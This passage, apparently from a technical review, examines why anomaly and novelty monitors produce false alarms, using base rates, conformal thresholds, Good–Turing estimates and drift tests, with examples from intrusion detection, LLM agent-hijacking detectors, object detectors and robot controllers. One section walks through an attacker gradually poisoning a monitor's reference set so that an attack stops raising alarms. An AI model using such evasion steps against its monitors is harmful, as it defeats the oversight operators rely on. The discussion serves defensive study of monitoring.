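Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this argument to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. Each day there are two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of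 intrusions at that false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real falls only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, that share drops to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. The anomaly detectors in the studies Axelsson compared had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the formula applies to any detector.

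In the phishing experiment, precision fell when bad emails became rarer. About half of the original test emails were phishing or spam, and the best of the three models, with its conformal threshold, had a precision of 99.4%. When Bista and colleagues reduced the share of bad emails to 2%, the precision of the same model and threshold fell to 77.6%. At one bad email in 10,000, the same error rates would give a precision below 2%.

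Danger can be more common than that. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical behavior, assumes that about 8% of the queries people send to deployed models are malicious. At that base rate, a monitor with 50% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 81%. Its precision would fall to 34% at a base rate of 1%, and to 0.5% at one in 10,000. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be correct when an operator is looking for mildly improper requests than when the operator is looking for rare catastrophes.

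A detector that runs often can also produce many false alarms, even when each check is unlikely to raise one. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a conformal threshold with α set to 0.1% on data sampled every ten seconds, and calculates that this still produces a false alarm about every three hours.

### Splitting harmless traffic into familiar and novel

So far f has been a single number, as it is in Axelsson's formula. For an anomaly monitor it is an average over two very different groups. Let v be the novelty rate, here the share of harmless traffic that comes from outside the reference source. The monitor flags familiar harmless cases at a rate a and novel harmless cases at a rate b. Then

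- f = (1 − v) × a + v × b

Whether a case is novel depends on where it comes from, not on its score, so a monitor can flag a familiar case or fail to flag a novel one. Conformal calibration limits a but not b, and a monitor that is good at detecting novelty will have a high b.

Suppose a monitor checks a million cases, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches half of the dangerous ones, so it raises 50 real alarms. It also flags 1% of familiar harmless cases and 90% of novel harmless ones.

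| Novelty rate v | False alarms from familiar cases | False alarms from novel cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 10,000 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1% | about 9,900 | about 9,000 | 0.26% |
| 5% | about 9,500 | about 45,000 | 0.09% |
| 20% | about 8,000 | about 180,000 | 0.03% |

Precision is already poor with no novelty at all, because danger is so rare. With 5% novelty there are about 54,500 false alarms, over five times as many, although the monitor and its threshold have not changed. Novel cases cause most of the false alarms once v × b exceeds (1 − v) × a, which happens when

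- v > a / (a + b)

With a at 1% and b at 90%, the crossing point is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. So if just over one harmless conversation in a hundred is of a new kind, the retailer's staff will spend most of their time on these new conversations. The better the monitor is on familiar traffic, the lower the crossing point. With a at 0.1%, it is about 0.11%.

Improving the monitor on familiar cases cannot solve this. If a fell to zero while b stayed at 90%, the 5% of traffic that is novel would still produce about 45,000 false alarms, and precision would be 0.11%. For half of all alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only 50 false alarms per million cases. With a at zero and b at 90%, it would meet that limit only if no more than about 56 cases in the million, or one in 18,000, were novel and harmless.

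In practice b would not stay constant, because raising the threshold lowers a, b and recall together. If the engineers raise it until the monitor flags only 45% of novel harmless cases, the number of false alarms falls by half from 45,000. But if dangerous novel cases score much like harmless novel ones, the number of real alarms also falls by half from 50, and precision remains 0.11%. Raising the threshold improves precision only to the extent that dangerous novel cases score higher than harmless novel ones. Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap is a reason to doubt that they will.

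Statistical methods can control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, which seems to be what the operator needs. The best known, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × α / m, where α is the target rate, and flags the first k cases. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried it on a standard dataset of space-shuttle readings with a target of 20%. About 18% of the alarms were false, and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies.

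These procedures control the false discovery rate, but they count an alarm as false if the case came from the reference source, while the operator of a safety trigger cares whether the case is dangerous. A harmless question about yesterday's new product did not come from the reference source, so flagging it counts as a correct discovery. If the procedure flagged 50,000 novel harmless cases and 50 novel dangerous ones, its false discovery rate would be zero, even though 99.9% of the flagged cases would be harmless.

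### A measured case of a and b

Axelsson had suspected that tests missed this kind of error. In a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, without a matching rise in false alarms. Axelsson conjectured that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic, so the detectors never faced a "novel, but benign, situation". Axelsson could not check this because US export restrictions blocked access to the data.

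*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to such a check. An LLM agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email or payment services, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in what those tools return. The researchers trained detectors on labelled records of hijacked and normal sessions. They fixed each detector's threshold, then hid the names of more and more tools so that the detectors had to process them as unknown. For a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, the false alarm rate rose from 4.5% with every tool known (a in the notation above) to 73.7% with every tool unknown (b), although the harmless sessions were otherwise the same.

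The cause was an input for "unknown tool" that the network had never used in training. Its untrained value happened to push the network towards classifying sessions as attacks. When the researchers retrained the network with a fifth of the tool names randomly replaced by "unknown", its false alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid. So b depends on the detector's design, and a designer who expects a particular kind of novelty can sometimes greatly reduce b.

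An anomaly monitor might not benefit in the same way. When the retrained network learned to discount unknown tools, labelled attacks gave it other evidence to rely on. A monitor trained only on normal sessions would have to discount an unfamiliar tool as much in a hijacked session as in a harmless one.

### Why the usual measures conceal the problem

Researchers mostly report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate. In an example from Abbasi and colleagues, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for every true alarm. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation tested more than one share.

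The choice of harmless test cases is an even bigger problem for anomaly monitors. Standard tests take these cases from the reference source, which sets v to zero. Such a test can measure a with great precision but provides no information about b.

Adding a realistic number of novel harmless cases would correct the data but hardly change the AUROC. Suppose a dangerous case outscores a familiar harmless one 90% of the time and a novel harmless one 30% of the time. With no novel cases, the AUROC is 0.90. If 5% of the harmless cases are novel, it is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87. This small drop is compatible with the worked example, where the same 5% reduced precision by a factor of more than five.

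The effect on AUROC becomes obvious only when the test contains a lot of novelty. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 detection methods on images. In the standard version of their largest test, the harmless images came from ImageNet, which the classifiers had trained on. Another version added many harmless images that showed the same kinds of object but looked unfamiliar, such as blurred photographs or pictures in a different style. When the images to be detected were of the harder sort, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of AUROC. The AUROC of classifier confidence fell from 76% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure of the detectors, since a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown.

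The other common measure is the false alarm rate at 95% recall. Papers do not agree on what it means, though it sounds closer to what an operator needs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat familiar cases as the "positive" class and others treat unfamiliar cases as positive. With familiar cases as positive, the figure is the share of unfamiliar cases that the monitor misses, as in the tests by Li and colleagues. With unfamiliar cases as positive, it is the share of familiar cases that the monitor flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

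Even that version measures only a if the harmless cases come from the reference source. Suppose a monitor has an excellent false-positive rate of 1% at 95% recall. With 100 dangerous cases in a million, it raises 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%. If 5% of harmless traffic is novel and the monitor flags 90% of it, precision falls below 0.2%. The published false-positive rate is still 1% because it was measured only on cases from the reference source.

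The threshold behind the figure is also unrealistic. Researchers set it at the level that catches 95% of the unfamiliar cases in the test, so it usually differs from one test set to another. An operator has to choose one threshold before knowing what will arrive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting it on familiar data or a separate validation set and keeping it fixed across all the tests. Testers could then see how much recall varies between kinds of unfamiliar cases, but to measure b they would also need to include harmless cases from outside the reference source.

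## How often new cases arrive, and how a monitor absorbs them

The worked examples so far have assumed a novelty rate. An operator can estimate part of that rate from the reference set, namely the share of harmless cases that are new even though nothing about the service has changed. The rest comes from changes in what people ask and in the service itself, and the operator has to measure it by watching live traffic.

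### Estimating the chance of a new type

Suppose the retailer's staff sort 10,000 harmless conversations into types, such as "move a delivery date" or "return a damaged table", and find that 300 types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation belongs to a type not yet in the sample is

- chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of cases) = 300 / 10,000 = 3%

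To see why, suppose one of the 10,000 conversations, picked at random, had arrived last. The chance that its type appears nowhere in the other 9,999 is 3%, because 300 of the 10,000 conversations are of a type that occurs only once. The chance that the next real conversation will be of a new type is almost the same. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers, and linguists now use the estimate to work out how many words a language has.

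The estimate depends on how broadly the staff define a type. It will be close to zero if all delivery questions count as one type, because hardly any type will occur only once, and it will approach 100% if every distinct wording counts as a type, because nearly all of them will occur once. With a nearest-neighbour monitor, the threshold distance in effect defines the types, because the monitor treats a conversation as new when nothing in the reference set lies within that distance.

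If 3% of harmless conversations are of types the staff would call new, a monitor whose conformal threshold flags only 1% of harmless conversations must let through at least two thirds of the new ones. It will also let through any dangerous conversation that scores no higher than those new ones. Novelty of this kind therefore lowers recall without pushing the false alarm rate above its target.

The estimate is least reliable when new types are very rare. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the chance of a new type with a small relative error for every possible source. Good–Turing does well when a source has many rare types, but fails when each type is, say, half as common as the one before. The absolute error is then small because the true chance is tiny, but an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per 20,000 safe cases still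 needs to know whether that chance is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

### Types that run out and types that keep coming

A larger reference set helps if new types eventually run out. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer, gave one example in which they do and one in which they don't. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and asked what a billion miles of testing would achieve. The Good–Turing row below follows from his numbers.

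| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of types that testers see | practically all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is of a new type | almost 0% | about 99% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every type seen | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

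Both cars begin with the same rate of surprises, so a tester who counted only surprises could not tell them apart. They differ in how often the same type of surprise repeats. Koopman suspects that real roads have a heavy tail, meaning that each rare type is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they make up a substantial share of what happens.

Koopman's surprises are dangerous to the car, but the same arithmetic applies to harmless novelty. If the frequency of the retailer's r-th most common type of conversation is proportional to 1/r², the chance that the next conversation is of a new type falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of conversations collected. To cut that chance from 3% to 0.3%, the retailer would need a hundred times as many conversations, for a total of a million. To reach the one in 18,000 required in an earlier example, it would need about three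 billion. If each type were instead half as common as the one before, the cut from 3% to 0.3% would take only ten times as many conversations.

New combinations of familiar things can also produce a heavy tail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, but stay stopped for the worker until the sign is turned. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both arrangements. Koopman judges that self-driving companies spent tens of billions of dollars before accepting that they could not collect every such case.

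### Measured novelty in open services

The best-known figure for how often new cases arrive is the share of Google searches that Google has never seen before. Google put it at 25% in 2007 and has put it at 15% since 2013, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022). Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that Google's John Mueller had expected AI systems to raise the share, but found it still at about 15%. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025), so 15% is about two billion new queries a day.

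The share of Google queries that count as new depends on how far back the comparison goes. Schwartz, in *That 25% New Queries Figure?*, quotes Google's Matt Cutts, who said that 20–25% of a day's queries would be new compared with those of the previous month or so. A longer record would contain more of that day's queries, so fewer would count as new.

Chatbot prompts repeat much less often. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons that users made between pairs of chatbots from May to December 2024. It turned each prompt into a list of numbers and counted two prompts as duplicates if their lists had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, a threshold the analysts chose by reading examples. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day. This share fell at first as the record grew, then levelled off at 70–80%, as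 expected from a heavy tail. Arena's users come to test chatbots, and may try harder than most people to ask something original.

Broader types give a much lower novelty rate. In the March report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations with its Claude models to a standard catalogue of work tasks. Almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in an earlier sample. So the novelty rate of chatbot traffic can be about 75% or close to zero, depending mostly on whether a type is a particular question or a kind of work. The retailer's monitor measures distances between lists of numbers, as Arena did, so Arena's figure is the better guide to what it will face, though a looser threshold would lower the rate.

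Language alone can make a large share of traffic unfamiliar. *ShareChat* (2025) collected 142,808 chatbot conversations in 95 languages. English made up 61.8% and Japanese 18.0%, while the other 93 languages shared the remaining fifth, with less than 3% each. The mix also varies by place. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), Persian accounted for 11.3% of 37,845 conversations and Yoruba for 3.1%. An operator who built a reference set from the worldwide mix would find far more Persian in Australian traffic than in that set.

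### Steady novelty, drift and sudden change

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent cases from one unchanging source, so it measures only how often new cases arrive when the source stays the same. Real traffic also changes, sometimes gradually. For example, Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this to winter holidays and part to an influx of more casual users.

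Other changes arrive suddenly and affect many users at once. In the June report of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Usage also follows a weekly cycle. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, so a reference set from weekdays alone will represent weekend use poorly.

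A change in the proportions of familiar cases can break the conformal guarantee, even when no new type of case appears. Suppose tax questions make up 0.5% of the reference source and the monitor flags half of them, while its overall false alarm rate is 1%. If tax questions become eight times as common, they alone produce false alarms on 2% of traffic, and the overall rate rises to about 2.7%.

A deployment that mixes many users, tasks and tools has more of all three kinds of novelty. Steady novelty rises because there are more possible combinations. For example, 20 languages, 250 tasks and 30 tools allow 150,000 combinations, most of them rare. Drift rises because the overall mix shifts whenever one group of users grows faster than the others. Sudden changes become more frequent because each tool adds its own. If each of the 30 tools changes its output format once a year, a new format reaches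 the monitor about every twelve days.

Sudden change is also the hardest to staff for, because the alarms arrive together. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, an interview with Yoshida, Koopman makes this point about robotaxis. If all the traffic lights in a city fail and 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 need help at the same time, as robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco. An operator who staffs for the average number of alarms will have too few people for such an event.

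### Adding reviewed cases to the reference set

The usual remedy for harmless novelty is to make it familiar. At the retailer, the absorption loop would work like this:

1. The monitor flags a question about a sofa that went on sale yesterday.
2. A member of staff reads the conversation.
3. The staff member labels it harmless.
4. The engineers add it to the reference conversations that the monitor has stored, so that similar questions score lower.
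5. The engineers reset the threshold, using scores from a fresh set of harmless conversations that the monitor has not stored.

With a nearest-neighbour score and k = 1, staff need to review only one question for its close copies to count as familiar. With k = 10, they may have to review ten, but the higher setting protects against a single bad example.

This is more dependable than retraining a neural network. In the same essay on edge cases, Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

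Engineers can easily set the new threshold too high by adding the reviewed alarms to the 9,999 conversations that set the old one. Every reviewed alarm has a high score, so the alarms are not a fair sample of harmless traffic. Suppose the engineers add 200. About 300 of the 10,199 scores now lie above the old threshold, but a monitor with a 1% target flags only conversations that would rank in roughly the top 100. About two thirds of the harmless conversations that used to cause alarms will pass, and so will dangerous ones with similar scores. To avoid this, the engineers need a random sample of recent conversations, including those that caused no alarm, and staff have to check those too.

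### Limits of absorption

A review prevents more alarms the more often its type of case comes back. Ten thousand customers may ask about the new sofa, and a handful of reviews will prevent most of those alarms. The loop therefore works well for sudden changes that affect many cases at once, provided staff can review the first wave of alarms. It helps little with a heavy tail of rare types, because reviewing a type that never returns prevents no later alarms. In Koopman's example with 100,000 types, engineers who absorbed every surprise in a billion miles would prevent only 1% of later ones. Similarly, after Arena had accumulated prompts for months, about three quarters of each day's prompts were still new.

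Reviewers can also run out of time. In the earlier example with a million cases and 5% novelty, the monitor raised about 54,500 false alarms. If those cases arrive every day and each review takes three minutes, the operator needs about 340 reviewers working eight-hour days. With fewer reviewers, the backlog grows every day, and the monitor keeps flagging types of cases that reviewers haven't labeled yet.

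An operator might skip the review and train the monitor on whatever inputs arrive. Shah tested a method called WOODS, which trains a detector on an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. On flowers it reached an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.952 for energy fine-tuning, which used the same unfamiliar images with labels. About half of Shah's mixture was unfamiliar. Dangerous inputs would make up a far smaller share of real traffic, which would presumably make learning without labels even harder.

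Reviewers also make mistakes. The same example had about 1,090 false alarms for every real one, and somebody who has just read a thousand harmless conversations may well mistake a dangerous one for harmless. Missing an ordinary alarm lets one dangerous case through. If that case is added to the reference set, the monitor can miss similar cases too, until somebody finds and removes the first one.

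A patient attacker could exploit this even if reviewers label every message correctly. Suppose that k = 1, the threshold distance is 1 and the attack lies 5 from the nearest reference conversation. The attacker first sends a slightly odd but harmless message 1.1 from that conversation, in the direction of the attack. It causes an alarm, a reviewer labels it harmless, and the engineers add it to the reference set. The attacker then sends harmless messages at 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4, and each is added in the same way. The attack now lies only 0.6 from a reference conversation and causes no alarm. The engineers can make this harder by keeping an untouched copy of the original reference set and giving a second review to any absorbed conversation that lies far from it.

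A baseline can also shift toward abnormal data without an attacker, as *The Price of Self-Calibration* found for monitors that adapt to slow faults. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe a related problem in tests that rank each new score among all the scores seen so far. As scores from after a change accumulate, they come to look typical, so the evidence of the change weakens. Their own test compares every score with a fixed reference set.

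### Testing the whole stream for change

That test belongs to a family called conformal martingales, which look for a change in the stream as a whole. They use the conformal p-values from the previous section, which spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as new cases come from the reference source. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the method as gambling. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each p-value before seeing it:

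- new wealth = old wealth × (1 + ε × (p − 0.5))

The gambler sets ε to −1 to bet on a low p-value, +1 to bet on a high one and 0 to sit out. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the gambler chooses, so no strategy makes money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the source has changed. The probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so an operator who raises the alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. A monitor that tests each case separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate, can keep raising false alarms on about one in every hundred harmless cases indefinitely.

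The martingale can detect a change that no single case reveals. Suppose a shift leaves the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. A gambler who always bets on low p-values reaches 100 after about 27 conversations. A monitor that flags p-values of 1% or less has only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm in those 27 conversations.

That gambler knew when to start betting. One who bet low on every conversation through 1,000 uneventful ones would lose so much money that the alarm would then take about 290 shifted conversations. Liu and colleagues address this by dividing the initial money among many gamblers. A new gambler starts betting at each step, and those who haven't started hold their cash. They ran their test on 8,000 clean photographs followed by corrupted ones, with a reference set of 1,000. It needed a median of 51 corrupted photographs to raise the alarm,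 compared with 245 for an earlier method. They also proved that some slowing is unavoidable for any test that limits its lifetime chance of a false alarm.

A test of this kind is nearly useless against rare danger. A fixed reference set is a sample of its source, so Liu and colleagues charge the gambler a small tax on each bet to allow for sampling error. With 9,999 reference scores and 95% confidence, the average p-value has to move by more than about 0.014 before the gambler can expect a profit. If 1% of conversations became attacks with p-values close to zero, the average would fall by only 0.005. The gambler would then have no reason to expect a profit, even though a monitor that scores each case on its own would flag those attacks.

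An alarm about the stream doesn't mean the change is harmful, either. In one test by Prinster and colleagues, on medical spending data, a population shift made a model's prediction ranges more likely to contain the true value, but a standard martingale still raised an alarm. Their version of the martingale gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new traffic, and raises an alarm only if this doesn't account for the change. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to correct. If only the main one does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as when a new infection makes children unusually ill. The main martingale needs the true outcomes, which the retailer would have only for conversations that staff had read.

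*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses conformal martingales to decide when to retrain a prediction model. The retailer could use one to decide when its 1% threshold is no longer accurate and staff should collect a new reference set.

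## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

An unfamiliar case can be dangerous even when nobody means any harm, because the AI system may handle it badly. Engineers who build image classifiers and robots often use novelty detection for this reason. A network learns from its training data, so they expect it to be least reliable on inputs unlike that data. But the retailer's assistant may correctly answer an unusual question in Welsh, and it may get an everyday question about refunds wrong because the refund policy has changed. A novelty alarm is a good warning of error only if both kinds of case are uncommon.

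### Novelty as a stand-in for error

The argument against relying on novelty in this way goes back to Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They proposed judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a model f is the set of inputs it gets right:

- scope of f = {x : f(x) = the true answer for x}

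A perfect monitor flags everything outside the model's scope and nothing inside it. Two networks trained on the same data will have different scopes. Whether an input is OOD, however, depends only on the task and the training data, and it can be hard to decide. In one example, a network's accuracy on a set of test photographs fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9% as the researchers brightened the photographs in three steps. It isn't clear at which step the photographs stop being in-distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can check which predictions are wrong.

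Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images and tested two networks on every pairing, which gave 54 scenarios. A third of the unfamiliar sets showed new kinds of object, a third contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and a third contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. The researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels to flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. Even with new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network got some familiar images wrong. It missed a larger share of errors on altered images and attacks, and flagged many images that the network had classified correctly.

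The simulated detector was already perfect, so a better score could not catch the errors it missed. The tests with new objects also favor novelty detection, because a classifier has no label for a new kind of object and so always gets it wrong.

The share of errors that a novelty detector misses also depends on how much of the test is unfamiliar. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 images of new objects. It gets 630 of the familiar images and all 10,000 of the new ones wrong, so a detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones misses about 6% of the errors. If only 5% of 100,000 images show new objects, the network makes 5,985 errors on familiar images and 5,000 on new ones, and the same detector misses 54% of them. If that 5% instead consists of brightened photographs that the network gets right 55.2% of the time, the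 detector misses 73% of the errors, and more than half of the images it flags are ones the network got right.

The researchers then compared six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them. It had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images, so someone choosing a monitor by its OOD results could have overlooked it. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several later studies in which methods designed for OOD detection generally did worse at predicting errors.

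Guérin and colleagues also found a simple improvement, which is to leave misclassified images out of the monitor's training data. One of their networks had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 treats those errors as normal. Leaving such images out raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

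Novelty predicts error better in some fields than in others. *MOOD* (2026) tested 15 novelty detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar materials best when the models' error rose most on the unfamiliar ones.

### Pedestrians that a detector misses

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image. If it overlooks a pedestrian, its output gives no sign that anything is wrong. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict these misses. They labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8, a widely used detector, missed at least one person in it, and safe otherwise. The monitor takes internal features from YOLOv8 and from DINO, a general-purpose image model, and converts each set into a list of 64 numbers. Training makes the two lists point in similar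 directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones, and the monitor raises an alarm when the angle between them is too large. An unfamiliar object in the background should not cause an alarm unless YOLOv8 is likely to miss a person.

The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of safe images in a validation set, and kept it fixed for all later tests. They compared the monitor with novelty detectors on ordinary photographs and on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

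| | People found, familiar images | People found, unfamiliar images | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3% | 29.1% | – | – |
| Best novelty detector in each test | 65.5% | 32.8% | 54.3% | 68.9% |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | 84.5% | 34.2% | 92.9% | 80.3% |

The "people found" columns give YOLOv8's recall on the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor raises this recall by rejecting images, not by detecting people YOLOv8 missed. AUROC here measures how well each method separates unsafe images from safe ones.

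The novelty detectors did little better than guessing on familiar photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues expected this, since a model's mistakes on familiar images need not involve anything new. On unfamiliar images, the trained monitor's lead was smaller, and novelty detectors did better than it on two of the six kinds. On sketches, for example, one novelty detector raised the share of people found to 34.1%, compared with 29.5% for the trained monitor.

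The paper's conclusion gives a detection rate of about 85% for both familiar and novel images, but its results show 34.2% for the novel ones. YOLOv8 therefore missed about two thirds of the people in the novel images that the monitor accepted, which is far too many for the monitor to be the only safeguard.

The comparison also favors the trained monitor because it learned from labelled failures, while the main novelty detectors learned only from safe images. When the researchers kept the labels and both sets of features but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier, the model found 83.7% of the people in the familiar images that the monitor accepted. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the labels and the combined features rather than the angle.

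### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

Some tests make novelty detectors for object detection look worse than they are. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 13% of the objects in widely used out-of-distribution test sets belong to familiar classes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, explains the problem. The test sets label whole images as unfamiliar, not single objects. If such an image contains a car and the object detector correctly identifies it, the test counts that detection as an error unless the novelty detector rejects it.

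Suppose an object detector reports 1,000 objects in the supposedly unfamiliar images, but 130 of them are familiar. If a novelty detector rejects all 870 unfamiliar objects and accepts 95% of the familiar ones, the test counts these roughly 124 correct acceptances as errors. A better object detector finds more of the familiar objects, which increases the number of false errors. Conversely, some of the supposedly familiar images contain unfamiliar objects, such as penguins and camels, which distort a threshold meant to accept 95% of familiar objects.

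Cleaner test sets would improve the published scores, but Guérin and colleagues' objection would remain, because their simulated detector had a perfect score and still missed errors. Wu and colleagues also changed the object detector itself, training it to treat artificial objects that resemble familiar ones as background. This cut one YOLO model's false detections of unfamiliar objects by 91% on a set of driving images. After such training, the objects are still unfamiliar but cause far fewer errors, so a novelty alarm about them is less useful.

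### Robots that succeed in unfamiliar conditions

Learned robot controllers provide a more direct test, because each attempt at a task ends in success or failure. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ran 1,400 simulated attempts under seven kinds of change, such as a different camera position, different lighting or a reworded instruction. The robot succeeded in 751 of them, so an operator who stopped it whenever conditions were unfamiliar would have interrupted a success more than half the time. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when objects were moved to 77.5% when the camera was moved.

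Zhu and colleagues built a novelty detector that checks the scene before the robot moves. They also built an error predictor, which learns from labelled successes and failures and updates its estimate as the robot acts. Their counts are enough to compare three alarm rules on the unfamiliar attempts.

| Alarm rule | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector, before the first action | 93% | 77% | 51% |
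| Error predictor, its estimate after 60 actions | 71% | 13% | 83% |
| Error predictor, any alarm in the first 60 actions | 84% | 51% | 59% |

The error predictor is much more precise if the operator can wait for 60 of the 220 permitted actions. An operator who has to stop the robot at the first alarm loses most of that advantage. The predictor's AUROC was 0.69 after ten actions and 0.85 after 60. Novelty detection is therefore more useful when the first few actions could do damage. However, a failure in this experiment means only that the robot did not finish its task in time, and most such failures would not hurt anyone.

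*SAFE* (2025) calls it "overly restrictive" to treat every unseen situation as a failure when a robot is meant to handle many tasks. Novelty still matters, since the earlier evaluations it reports put the success rates of such robots at 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones. Its error predictor had an average AUROC of 81% on the tasks it had trained on and 78% on new tasks, while a method based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 80% to 67%. That method measured distance from past failures as well as past successes, so its scores don't show how well a pure novelty detector would do.

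A controller's errors can also make its situation look more familiar than it is. Some robots use a learned model to predict the result of an action, then check whether the predicted state is familiar. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves that if the model responds too weakly to unusual actions, its prediction can stay within the range the detector accepts as familiar while being badly wrong. For example, a model that underestimates the effect of a hard push will predict an ordinary scene, and the detector will accept the push.

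### A novelty signal that added no advantage

Better measures of novelty might still help, but it is easy to credit an improvement to the wrong cause. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new signal on policies that had learned by trial and error to control simulated robots and play simple games. One model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and another works backwards from the next state to the current one. The signal is the difference between them:

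- contrast = log q_forward(next state, given state and action) − log q_backward(state, given next state and action)

Some normal movements are hard to predict in either direction, and the researchers hoped that subtraction would cancel this shared difficulty. The detector measures how far the contrast is from its usual value at that point in a run, then averages that distance over the last 20 steps.

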